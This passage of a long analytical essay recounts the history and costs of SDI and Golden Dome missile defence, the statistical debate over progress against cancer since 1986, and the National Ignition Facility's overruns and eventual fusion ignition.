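In another 1988 report on SDI, GAO put the program's appropriations for fiscal 1984 through 1987 at $7.39 billion. Congress regularly provided less than the administration wanted. The Defense Department received about $2.8 billion of the roughly $3.7 billion it requested for fiscal 1986, and about $3.2 billion of the roughly $4.8 billion it requested for 1987. Annual funding then stayed at roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, bringing the total to about $30 billion by 1993. Even the reduced 1987 budget was more than twice the National Cancer Institute's.

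By the time the physicists published their study, the SDI office was already turning to kinetic weapons for the first stage of a defence. An interceptor destroys a missile by hitting it rather than burning through it, but it must reach the missile before the engines stop, so many satellites must carry them in low orbits. Wood and his colleagues at Livermore proposed Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that would each find and strike a missile without central control.

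In January 1991, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack of up to about 200 warheads. The new plan included about 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles. The Gulf War, in which Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, made regional defence more urgent. In May 1993 the Clinton administration ended SDI, renamed its office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. It also cancelled Brilliant Pebbles.

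Some of the work survived. SDI supported early versions of the interceptors that became the Patriot PAC-3 and THAAD, which protect limited areas from shorter-range missiles. Astronomers benefited from military research on correcting laser beams for atmospheric turbulence. Air Force and other military scientists had learned to make an artificial star by shining a laser into the upper atmosphere, measure how the air distorted its light, and cancel the distortion with a flexible mirror. Large observatories adopted the method after the government declassified the work in 1991. The research had begun before SDI, so the program deserves only part of the credit.

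The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) credits SDI with tremendous technological advances but acknowledges that the United States stopped far short of its goal and still has no boost-phase defence. It attributes this to inconsistent priorities and funding. Those may explain why some projects ended, but more money would not have removed the Soviet Union's ability to respond.

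### Did SDI change Soviet policy?

Supporters often argue instead that SDI convinced Soviet leaders they could not afford to compete. This claim needs separate evidence, because a program can alarm an opponent whether or not its weapons would work.

Mikhail Gorbachev took SDI seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined its SDI research to the laboratory, and the talks collapsed when Reagan refused. But Soviet scientists had advised that countermeasures would be much cheaper than a matching defence. Within five months Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he signed the treaty in December 1987 with the program still running. SDI affected the negotiations, but it is much harder to show that it caused Gorbachev's reforms or the Soviet collapse, because the Soviet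 economy was in serious trouble before Reagan's speech.

### Missile defence since SDI

In February 2010 the United States tested a beam weapon much like those in the 1987 study, using an iodine laser on an Air Force jumbo jet to destroy a short-range missile in its boost phase. The laser was in the megawatt class, a few hundred times as powerful as the one the physicists had described, but the aircraft would have had to fly close to the launch site. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had said in 2009 that a useful version needed a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful, and the program ended soon after the test.

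In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. It now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that try to hit warheads in space. The American Physical Society returned to the subject in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025). The report estimated that the United States had spent about $400 billion, in 2020 dollars, on missile defence over more than 65 years, and found that no system had been shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. It considered only attacks from North Korea with one missile or ten in quick succession, a far easier problem than Reagan's. Even so, it expected American capabilities to remain low for the next 15 years.

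In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national defence, soon named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. In May he promised it within three years for $175 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes* reports that he claimed it would protect the country "close to 100%". It also reports that Congress had provided nearly $25 billion by the end of the year without receiving a detailed spending plan.

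The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), CBO assumed 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched almost together. So many would be needed because few would be close enough to a missile during its three to five minutes of boost. Each satellite would last about five years, so the government would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) points out that CBO also thought the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

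General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts the cost at $185 billion and says CBO is estimating a different system from the one he is building. Because the design is not public, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference in cost comes from his system being smaller. The Space Force has given twelve companies agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for prototype space interceptors. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that completion has slipped to 2035 and that Guetlein will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

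Golden Dome's stated purpose now looks narrower than Trump's original promise. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) described it in October as defence against rogue attacks and strikes aimed at the country's leadership. Most of the roughly $17.5 billion the administration wants for fiscal 2027 depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Guetlein has warned that the effort would probably end without the additional money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026).

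## The dispute over cancer statistics since 1986

The results of the War on Cancer appear in the national death records every year, but experts still could not agree whether the campaign was working. The dispute became public in May 1986, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith 1986). John Bailar, a Harvard biostatistician who had once worked at the NCI, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa wrote that "we are losing the war against cancer". They wanted the government to move money from treatment research to prevention.

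### Choosing a measure

Bailar and Smith began by showing that the answer depended on the measure. Their data on deaths came from death certificates, and their data on new cases and survival came from NCI registries that covered about a tenth of the population. The last two rows are for white patients only.

| Measure | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1962–82 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
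| Deaths per 100,000 people, 1962–82 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| The same, adjusted for age | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000, adjusted for age, 1973–81 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Five-year relative survival, 1973–78 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +2.4 points |

Most of the extra deaths occurred because there were more Americans and more of them were old. Dividing by the population corrects for growth but not for ageing. Suppose cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 older people. If a tenth of the population is in the older group, the overall rate is 145 per 100,000. If that share grows to 15 percent, the rate rises by a third, to 192.5, although nobody's risk at a given age has changed. Age-adjusted mortality removes the effect of ageing by weighting each age group's death rate by that group's share of the population in one fixed year, in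 this case 1980.

Bailar and Smith thought age-adjusted mortality from all cancers combined was the best single measure of progress. Death is the outcome people care about most, and the death rate changes little when doctors change what they count as cancer. Combining all cancers also prevents anyone from reporting only those that support their case. The combined death rate had risen slowly in the United States.

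Much of the rise came from lung cancer, which was nearly all due to smoking. Excluding lung cancer turned an 8 percent increase since 1950 into a 13 percent decrease, and some of Bailar and Smith's colleagues thought this was the fairer figure. Bailar and Smith replied that cancers of the stomach and cervix should then be excluded too, because they had declined for reasons largely unrelated to treatment. The rate for the remaining cancers was 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980. Bailar and Smith acknowledged that mortality had fallen notably among people under 30, but they made up only 1 to 2 percent of cancer deaths. They called some 35 years of work focused on treatment a "qualified failure".

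### Why survival can mislead

The NCI preferred to measure past progress by five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. It usually reported relative survival, which corrects for other causes of death. Survival is a good measure in a clinical trial, where researchers assign similar patients to different treatments and measure survival from the same point. But across a whole population, it can rise without anyone living longer.

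One reason is lead-time bias. Suppose a man dies of cancer at 70. If his doctors find the tumour at 67, when he develops symptoms, he lives for three years after diagnosis and lowers the five-year survival rate. If a screening test finds the same tumour at 60 and treatment does not help, he still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor. A test that found every cancer seven years earlier could therefore raise the five-year survival rate sharply even if no one lived longer.

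The other reason is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Suppose 1,000 people have progressive cancers and 440 of them are alive five years later, a survival rate of 44 percent. A new test then finds the same 1,000 cancers and 2,000 harmless ones. If everyone with a harmless cancer is alive after five years, 2,440 of the 3,000 patients have survived, and the survival rate is 81 percent even though the same 560 people have died.

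Bailar and Smith gave several signs that this was already happening. Reported breast cancer jumped in 1974, when many women got mammograms (breast X-rays) after learning that the wives of the President and Vice President had the disease, but breast cancer mortality did not change. Pathologists who examined prostate tissue from old men often found microscopic cancers in about a quarter of them, far more than ever became ill. The best evidence came from lung cancer screening trials. Doctors found more cancers, and found them earlier, in the people they screened than in a randomly chosen comparison group. The screened patients had much better survival, but overall mortality was hardly any lower.

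Some increases in survival are real. Better treatment keeps patients alive, and early detection helps if doctors can cure the tumour at that stage but not later. To tell real increases from spurious ones, one has to check whether mortality falls too.

### What mortality misses

Vincent DeVita, still the NCI director, told his advisory board that the article was "purposely misleading", according to The Cancer Letter's *Bailar NEJM Article "Irresponsible, Purposely Misleading," Ignored Facts, DeVita Tells NCAB* (1986). In a letter to the journal, he and David Korn of Stanford made the more useful objection that people who died of cancer in 1982 had often been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975, when the new money had barely begun to arrive.

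Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, expected survival to improve before mortality fell. He pointed out that 18 percent of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986) also quotes James Holland, the leukemia specialist from the Senate panel, who said that researchers did not report good results from chemotherapy after breast surgery until about 1976, too late for the treatment to spread through ordinary hospitals and affect deaths by 1982.

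Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer was the main exception, and it caused only 9 percent of cancer deaths. If survival had improved greatly by 1981, the mortality figures for 1983 should have shown it, and they did not. This was a good answer for cancer as a whole but not for breast cancer, and it did not address the slow spread of new treatments. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist, wrote to the journal that fewer than 35 percent of oncologists in a 1985 survey gave younger women with breast cancer the stronger drug combinations, which he thought saved more lives.

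Critics also objected that the average hid two opposite trends. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas compared 1950 with 1980 and found that mortality had fallen in every age group under 50 and risen in every group over 50. Excluding cancers of the lung, stomach and cervix, mortality had fallen in every group under 65. They suspected that doctors in 1950 had missed many cancers in the elderly, which would exaggerate the later increase. DeVita made a similar case with newer figures. The Los Angeles Times' *‘War on Cancer’ Strategy Challenged by Critics* reported that from 1973 through 1986 the cancer death rate fell 3.2 percent among people under 65, or 9.5 percent without lung cancer, and 34.8 percent among children.

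Bailar and Smith thought such percentages exaggerated the gains because cancer seldom kills the young. Among people aged 30 to 34, cancer mortality had dropped by 31 percent, or 7.8 deaths per 100,000. Among those aged 65 to 69, it had risen by 21 percent, or 125 deaths per 100,000. They also refused to give more weight to deaths before 65, since that would imply some lives were worth less than others. Holland thought it mattered much more to cure a young patient than one of 75. More data could not have settled this part of the dispute, because it was about the value of saving a life at different ages.

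The hardest problem with mortality is that it depends on both how many people get cancer and what share of them die of it. Suppose 100 people in a town get cancer and 60 die. If smoking then raises the number of cases to 130 while better treatment cuts the share who die to half, 65 die, so mortality has risen even though treatment has improved. Mortality is therefore a fair measure of the whole national effort, including the effort against smoking, but a poor measure of what treatment research has achieved.

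Greenwald drew a similar distinction in the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*. He said scientists had already shown that tobacco causes cancer, so the remaining deaths from smoking were a failure of society and not of research. This is a reasonable defence of the scientists, but it helps the politicians who had promised a cure less, because they could have acted against tobacco themselves.

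### How much prevention could promise

Bailar and Smith based their case for prevention largely on smoking. They wrote that the country had reversed the historic trend in scarcely 20 years of "half-hearted effort", and that research on preventing other cancers might deserve sharp increases in funding, even at the expense of treatment research. The NCI replied that it already spent 28 to 30 percent of its budget on prevention, but Bailar said spending on treatment research was three to four times that on prevention. The two sides evidently defined the categories differently, and Bailar later conceded that much research was too basic to count as either.

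Albert Braverman, a Brooklyn oncologist, raised a more basic objection in another letter, asking how many cancers besides lung cancer anyone knew how to prevent. Jan van Eys, a childhood cancer specialist in Houston, also objected, writing that doctors could sometimes treat a disease by trial and error but had to understand it to prevent it. That may be too strong, since people could avoid lung cancer by not smoking long before biologists knew how smoke damages cells. But someone first had to identify smoking as the cause, and nobody had identified the causes of many other common cancers.

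Prevention was also an immature science, apart from a few known causes such as tobacco. By the 1980s many scientists hoped that beta-carotene, a pigment in vegetables, would protect smokers from lung cancer. In January 1996 researchers stopped an NCI-funded trial in about 18,000 people at high risk, mostly smokers and former smokers, because those taking beta-carotene and vitamin A had developed 28 percent more lung cancers than those taking a placebo.

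Bailar held to his view when he and Heather Gornik, a colleague at the University of Chicago, updated the figures through 1994 in *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997). Age-adjusted mortality had risen from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 203.0 in 1991, then fallen to 200.9 in 1994. Since 1970 it had fallen by about 25 percent among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20 percent among older people. They also gave a new example of how unreliable case counts could be. The reported rate of prostate cancer had doubled between 1974 and 1990 as doctors began to use a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), with no visible effect on mortality.

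Because the trends in younger and older people diverged, the choice of standard population affected the measured change in mortality. Bailar and Gornik used the 1990 population, which was older than that of 1970 and so gave more weight to the ages at which mortality had risen. They found that mortality fell 1.0 percent from 1991 to 1994. The NCI, using the 1970 population and one more year of data, reported a fall of 2.6 percent. Neither was wrong, and the NCI said that no scientific rule determined which population to use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment* (1997).

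By then both sides agreed that the death rate had begun to fall. Bailar and Gornik predicted that it would keep falling, mainly because fewer people were smoking. They credited treatment with the much better outlook for children, whose death rates had roughly halved since the 1970s, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. Bailar and Gornik thought most other declines came from fewer cases or earlier detection. Samuel Broder, another former NCI director, told The Cancer Letter that it was "insane" to separate detection from treatment, because "you don't treat somebody with a diagnosis". He had a point, since early detection saves lives only if doctors can remove or destroy the tumour.

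Some of Bailar and Gornik's own data also support a larger role for treatment than they acknowledged. Breast cancer mortality among women under 55 had fallen by almost a quarter since 1970, and they noted that the decline was well established before mammography became common. Chemotherapy after surgery, which Holland had cited in 1986, probably explains part of the decline.

Bailar told reporters that two-thirds of the NCI budget should go to prevention. He had little evidence for that share, and many of the people promising cures had little more for their predictions. When The Cancer Letter asked how he had chosen the figure, he called it a "rubber number" based on his forty years of following the field.

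### The record to 2023

The decline in cancer mortality continued, as both sides had expected. *Progress Against Cancer Mortality* (Kratzer, Siegel and colleagues, 2021) compared the death rate in 2019 with the rate in 1971, the year of the National Cancer Act. UPI (2021) gives the figures as 199 deaths per 100,000 in 1971, 215 at the peak in 1991 and 146 in 2019. Mortality had therefore fallen 27 percent since the act and 32 percent since the peak. These rates are not directly comparable with Bailar's, because Kratzer and colleagues adjusted them to the population of 2000.

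Mortality trends varied greatly among cancers. The American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in ‘War on Cancer’* (2021) reports that mortality fell for 12 of the 15 cancers studied, by up to 70 percent for stomach and cervical cancer. It rose for pancreatic cancer. Lung cancer mortality was 44 percent below its 1993 peak, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

The American Cancer Society announced in January 2026 that cancer mortality in 2023, the latest year covered, was 34 percent below its peak. That is a little under 30 percent below the 1971 rate. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the society's annual report, estimates that the decline had averted 4.8 million deaths since 1991. The society calculates such totals by comparing actual deaths with the number expected if death rates had stayed at their peak. The peak is a favourable starting point because smoking had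 helped to create it. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) shows how much the starting year can matter. Men's cancer mortality in 2006 was 21 percent lower than in 1990 but only 11 percent lower than in 1970.

The number of cancer deaths is still rising because there are more old people. The American Cancer Society expected about 626,000 in 2026, nearly 50% more than in 1982.

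Survival rates still make headlines. Five-year relative survival reached 70 percent for patients diagnosed from 2015 to 2021, up from about half in the mid-1970s. Rebecca Siegel, who led the report, called this a "stunning victory" in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lead time and overdiagnosis must account for part of the increase, especially in prostate and breast cancer, where screening became common. But they explain much less of the gains in advanced disease, since a cancer that has already spread is seldom harmless. Survival rose from 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 35 percent for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, and from 2 percent to 10 percent for lung cancer at that stage.

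Even these comparisons are flawed, because modern scans detect small deposits that doctors would once have missed, and some patients once classed as having localised disease are now classed as having metastatic disease. These patients are sicker than the typical localised patient but healthier than the typical metastatic one, so moving them raises average survival in both groups although nobody lives longer. But mortality was falling at the same time, so the whole gain is unlikely to be an artefact. Bailar and Gornik had warned in 1997 that the optimism about molecular medicine sounded like earlier optimism about chemotherapy and viruses. The following year, the first patients received imatinib, the leukemia drug that blocks a single faulty enzyme. Bailar and Gornik had been right about most of the earlier promises, but they could not predict from that record which new idea would work.

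### Dividing the credit

Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, estimated how many cancer deaths prevention, screening and treatment had each averted. They used computer models from a research network that the NCI supports. The models simulate how people in each generation develop cancer, how often doctors detect it and how long patients live with the treatments of the time. Researchers fit the models to the real population, then run them again with one or more of the measures removed. The difference in deaths between the runs is the estimated effect of those measures. For lung cancer, the comparison run assumed that smoking had continued without tobacco control.

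The three kinds of measure together averted an estimated 5.94 million deaths from the five cancers in the study. The figures below are from the National Cancer Institute's summary of the study, *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors*.

| Cancer | Deaths without the measures, 1975–2020 | Deaths averted | Share from prevention or screening | Share from treatment |
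|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.2 million | 3.45 million | 98% (tobacco control) | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1 million | 25% (mammography) | 75% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 million | 940,000 | 79% (screening and removal of polyps) | 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | 56% (PSA tests) | 44% |
| Cervical | 370,000 | 160,000 | 100% (screening and removal of precancerous tissue) | 0% |

Prevention and screening account for 4.75 million of the averted deaths, or 80 percent. This supports Bailar's view, but the total depends heavily on lung cancer. Treatment accounts for about 45 percent of the averted deaths from the other four cancers combined. In breast cancer, which Holland and Bailar had argued about most directly, treatment accounts for three times as many averted deaths as screening.

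Goddard and colleagues also understated treatment's share of the deaths averted by leaving out childhood leukemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer, for which drugs did the most good. These cancers are uncommon, so including them would raise that share only modestly. All the estimates depend on the models, and nobody can observe how many Americans would have smoked without tobacco control.

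David Cutler, a Harvard economist, had ranked the causes differently in *Are We Finally Winning the War on Cancer?* (2008). He examined the 13 percent fall in mortality between 1990 and 2004 and put screening first, changes in behaviour such as smoking less second and, like Goddard and colleagues, treatment last. Part of the disagreement arises because Cutler was explaining an actual decline, whereas Goddard and colleagues compared the real country with an imaginary one. In 2004 lung cancer mortality among women was still near its highest level, so tobacco control had done little to reduce it below the 1990 level, but many more women would have died without tobacco control.

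### What the 1971 act can claim

Hardly any of the fall in cancer deaths from reduced smoking can be credited to the National Cancer Act. The Surgeon General had warned about smoking in 1964, and a separate law banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio at the start of 1971. Smoke-free laws and higher taxes followed over several decades. Adult smoking fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023. The NCI helped with research and, in the 1990s, with a campaign in 17 states, but it was one of many participants. Cervical screening was also well established before the act.

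Excluding the deaths averted by lung cancer prevention and cervical screening leaves about 2.4 million of the 5.94 million, a rough upper limit on what the expanded research program could have achieved in these five cancers by 2020. The program's real share must be smaller, because the first large trial of mammography began in 1963, before the act, and a British company developed the breast cancer drug tamoxifen. The NCI would also have kept some budget, probably a growing one, if Congress had never passed the act. Defenders of the act can add deaths averted in other cancers and those that its research will prevent after 2020.

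Europe offers a partial comparison. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* (La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli, 2021) estimated that falling death rates had averted nearly five million cancer deaths in the 27 countries of the European Union between 1989 and 2021. About a third of these were from stomach cancer, which has declined around the world largely because fewer people get it. These declines did not require an American law, but European doctors used drugs and trial results that the NCI had helped to pay for, so Europe does not show what would have happened without the act.

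Richard Schilsky, an oncologist who led large clinical trials, and his colleagues credit the act with starting much of the later progress by funding research, cancer centres and a national trial network, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The case is strongest for breast cancer, where NCI-funded hospital groups ran many of the trials that established drug treatment after surgery. Treatment prevented about 750,000 breast cancer deaths, and a substantial but unknown share of that is due to the act. Across the five cancers, treatment prevented about 1.2 million deaths and tobacco control about 3.4 million.

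## The National Ignition Facility, 1993–2026

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a stadium-sized laser at the Livermore laboratory. The Department of Energy approved it in 1993 to bring fusion fuel to ignition, the point at which the fuel keeps itself hot. Progress is easier to measure at NIF than in cancer research. The official test was a target gain above 1, which means that the fuel releases more energy than the laser beams deliver to the target. NIF passed it in December 2022, nineteen years after the date Livermore had first given.

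### From laser beam to burning fuel

Instead of holding a thin plasma in a magnetic field, laser fusion compresses a speck of deuterium and tritium so strongly that some of it fuses before it can fly apart. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, and an enormous density has to make up for a tiny confinement time in Lawson's criterion. At NIF it happens in four steps:

1. The 192 laser beams enter a hollow metal cylinder, about 11 millimetres long and 6 wide, through a hole at each end. They heat its inner wall to more than three million degrees Celsius, and the wall gives off X-rays.
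2. The X-rays strike a capsule two millimetres across, a shell of plastic or diamond with a layer of frozen fuel inside. The shell's outer surface blows off like rocket exhaust and drives the rest inwards at up to about 400 kilometres per second.
3. The fuel collides with itself at the centre and its motion turns into heat. A hot spot forms at more than 100 million degrees, with colder and denser fuel around it.
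4. Fusion starts in the hot spot. If the helium nuclei it produces supply heat faster than it leaks away, the burning spreads into the colder fuel. The reaction lasts about ten trillionths of a second.

Very little of the laser's energy reaches the fuel. In an August 2021 shot, the laser delivered about 1.9 megajoules (MJ) and the capsule absorbed about 0.24 MJ. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a 2007 talk, estimated that about 0.015 MJ would reach the fuel, less than 1 percent of what the laser supplies. Livermore accepted this loss because X-rays from the wall heat the capsule more evenly than separate beams would.

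The capsule must implode evenly because it has to shrink so much. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), it must end up about 40,000 times smaller, a reduction in volume that shrinks its radius by a factor of about 34. A shell with a radius of one millimetre finishes at about 0.03 millimetres. If one side travels 1 percent faster than the other, it gets about 0.01 millimetres ahead, a third of the final radius. The fuel is then lopsided, some of its motion never becomes heat, and the hot spot loses energy through the thin side.

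The shell can also mix into the fuel. When a light material pushes a heavier one, small bumps at the boundary grow into fingers, as they do when water sits on top of oil. In the capsule, hot, thin gas pushes on a dense shell, so bumps caused by a scratch or uneven X-rays can grow until bits of shell reach the hot spot. Carbon nuclei from the shell have six times the charge of hydrogen nuclei and make nearby electrons radiate much more strongly, which cools the hot spot.

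The beams must first reach the cylinder's wall, but the cylinder fills with plasma, which can scatter light back out of the holes or divert it from one beam into another.

### Why a weapons program paid

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. To find out whether its ageing warheads would still work, the Energy Department set up a program to replace tests with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which were needed to check the simulations. *The National Ignition Facility*, a report for Congress (Rowberg 2001), explains that a capsule ignited at NIF would reach temperatures and pressures like those in a weapon while releasing at least a million times less energy. The department planned to use about 85 percent of NIF's experiments for weapons physics. It also hoped the laser would keep weapons scientists in practice and attract new ones.

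Fusion energy was a secondary purpose of NIF. Rowberg thought the cost would be hard to justify for civilian science alone, and that a power plant was unlikely to use this type of laser. Even the other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, had doubts. Los Alamos expected NIF to be of limited use unless it achieved ignition and could test plutonium, and both reportedly recommended building fewer beams until Livermore could show that they worked.

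### The overrun of 1999

GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) traces how the estimates changed. The supporting research had a separate budget, so published figures for the original cost vary between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion. The last row comes from Rowberg.

| Estimate | Construction project | Supporting research | Total | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $1.07 billion | $1.00 billion | $2.07 billion | 2002 |
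| 1997 | $1.20 billion | $1.04 billion | $2.24 billion | 2004 |
| Energy Department, June 2000 | $2.12 billion | $1.14 billion | $3.26 billion | 2008 |
| GAO, June 2000 | $2.12 billion | $1.77 billion | $3.89 billion | 2008 |
| Energy Department, September 2000 | $2.25 billion | $1.20 billion | $3.45 billion | 2008 |

GAO's total was higher mainly because it included $491 million for designing and making the targets, which the department had classed as weapons research.

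Staff at Livermore knew about the overrun months before the Energy Department did. In December 1998 an engineer told the laboratory's laser director that NIF was $100 million to $400 million over budget and 12 to 18 months late. By mid-March 1999 about two dozen senior NIF officials agreed. That same month outside reviewers, who had not been told of the overrun, called NIF by far the best managed government project they had reviewed. A department official and NIF's project manager had edited the reviewers' draft. On June 11 the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, said publicly that the project was on budget and on schedule. He learned of the overrun in August, and the department announced it in September.

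A task force of the department's advisory board concluded that "no one gets a passing grade on NIF management", according to AIP's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns* (2000). GAO reported that officials admitted that they had known the first budget was too low and had accepted it because they thought Congress would not pay more. They had set aside 15 percent for surprises, when 25 to 35 percent would have been realistic. To save money, Livermore took apart a single-beam prototype that it could have used to study the problems that followed.

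The laboratory had also started construction before finishing essential research. GAO thought this could work for a simple project with a settled design, but NIF was complex and its design was still unsettled. According to Rowberg, it needed major advances in eight technologies. The worst problem was the last set of lenses before the target. The designers had cut the number of beams from 240 to 192, so each had to carry more energy, and tests then showed that small flaws in the glass grew with every shot. The lenses would survive at half the intended intensity, but the laser would then deliver less than 1 MJ, too little for ignition. Reviewers were confident that someone would find a solution. Rowberg was less sure, because the solution probably depended on basic research, where success is "only weakly dependent on funds available".

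Livermore finished NIF in March 2009 at a cost of $3.5 billion. According to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010), the project cost $1.4 billion more than estimated when construction began and finished seven years after its original completion date.

### The ignition campaign of 2009–2012

Livermore had reasons to expect ignition soon. The 2007 talk cited three decades of experiments on smaller lasers, simulation codes that had matched those experiments, and the Halite/Centurion underground tests, in which nuclear explosions had imploded fuel capsules. But Nova, Livermore's previous big laser, had delivered about 0.04 MJ of ultraviolet light, a forty-fifth of NIF's design energy. The codes also used separate models for how plasma scatters laser light, and the talk described those models as only then becoming predictive.

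JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, judged in 2005 and again in 2009 that ignition in 2010 was possible but unlikely. The campaign team was more hopeful. It planned its first attempt for late 2010 with only 1.2 to 1.3 MJ, because simulations indicated that better targets would make the full 1.8 MJ unnecessary. Early tests at 1.2 MJ were encouraging, with the plasma scattering away only 6 percent of the light, below the team's limit of 15 percent.

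The team also had less time than the schedule suggested. NIF opened with almost none of the measuring instruments that ignition experiments required, and installing and testing equipment took up about half of the three-year campaign, according to the laboratory's own *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*.

The best shots released a few thousand joules, roughly a thousandth of the laser's energy. David Crandall, an adviser at the Energy Department, summarised the views of outside experts in July 2012. His *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) reported that NIF was at 0.1 on an index that combined the fusion yield with the density of the compressed fuel, where 1 corresponded to a release of 1 MJ. An index value of 0.1 meant much less than a tenth of that energy, because the yield rises steeply once the fuel begins to heat itself.

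The reviewers praised the laser and its operators. The targets were the problem, and they fell short in several ways at once:

- **Heating.** To make the codes agree with the measured implosions, the team had to adjust the calculated X-ray heating by as much as 60 percent. Better data on the shell material reduced this to about 20 percent, which was still a large unexplained error.
- **Mixing.** The yield collapsed when the shell moved faster than 300 kilometres per second, and the design called for 370. At 300 the same mass carries only two-thirds of the energy. The cause was about 300 billionths of a gram of shell material in the hot spot, or a ten-thousandth of the shell.
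- **Compression.** The team did well on one measure, the fuel's density multiplied by its thickness, which reached 85 percent of what ignition required. The pressure at the centre was only a third to a half of the requirement.
- **Shape.** Neutron detectors indicated that too much fuel had gathered at the two poles.

The codes had predicted that these targets would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. Crandall called the gap between prediction and experiment the most important issue, because it made the codes "of limited utility" for choosing what to try next. NIF could fire too few of these shots for the team to test every combination of shell, cylinder and pulse. The team planned to try thicker shells and more laser power. The reviewers accepted this plan until the end of the year, but wanted a broader program afterwards to find out where the models were wrong. None of them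 expected ignition in 2012, though several were optimistic about the next few years.

The campaign ended on September 30, 2012, without ignition (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Physics Today, 2012). It was still of some use to the weapons program, because NIF's main purpose was to check simulations against experiments, and it had exposed large errors in some simulations.

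### Better targets and a sudden jump

To make the implosion more stable, the team strengthened the first part of the laser pulse. This reduced the growth of bumps on the shell but made the fuel harder to compress. In a talk on what had stopped the earlier design, Rosen (2014) reported that these more stable implosions could reach higher speeds. By then a shot had released more energy than the fuel had absorbed, though only about 1 percent of the laser energy.

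S&TR's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), an article in the laboratory's magazine, describes the next changes. In 2017 and 2018 the team tested diamond capsules, which performed well, but the cylinder was too wide for the 1.9 MJ that the laser could then supply, so the team narrowed it from 6.72 to 6.4 millimetres. It also began to use a plasma effect that had worried earlier designers, the transfer of energy between beams, to make the implosion rounder. Then it reduced the entrance holes from 3.64 to 3.1 millimetres, which cut their area by more than a quarter and kept more X-rays inside. It lowered the laser's peak power as well, so that more of the heating came late in the pulse.

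On August 8, 2021, these changes produced 1.37 MJ, about eight times the previous record. The target gain was 0.72, short of breakeven, but *National Ignition Facility’s laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* (Cartlidge, 2022) reports that the fuel met nine versions of Lawson's criterion. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion program, considered this the real ignition and called breakeven "the next public relations event". His scientific argument was sound, but the campaign had officially defined success as breakeven, so outsiders were right to keep waiting for it.

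Livermore then failed to repeat the result. The best of three or four further shots (counts differ) yielded about half as much energy, and the worst less than a fifth. The scientists suspected that tiny voids and pits in the diamond shells were to blame. Hurricane compared making the shells to baking bread, because the same recipe did not always give the same result. By this stage the scientists understood the physics well enough to produce ignition, but not reliably.

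Thicker shells and a little more laser energy got the team past breakeven on December 5, 2022, even though the capsule had known defects. A capsule with fewer defects did better the following July. The team adds tungsten to the diamond shells to keep stray X-rays from heating the fuel too early. Earlier shells had the tungsten in a layer with sharp edges, where mixing could start, so in 2025 the team made the amount rise and fall gradually.

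| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
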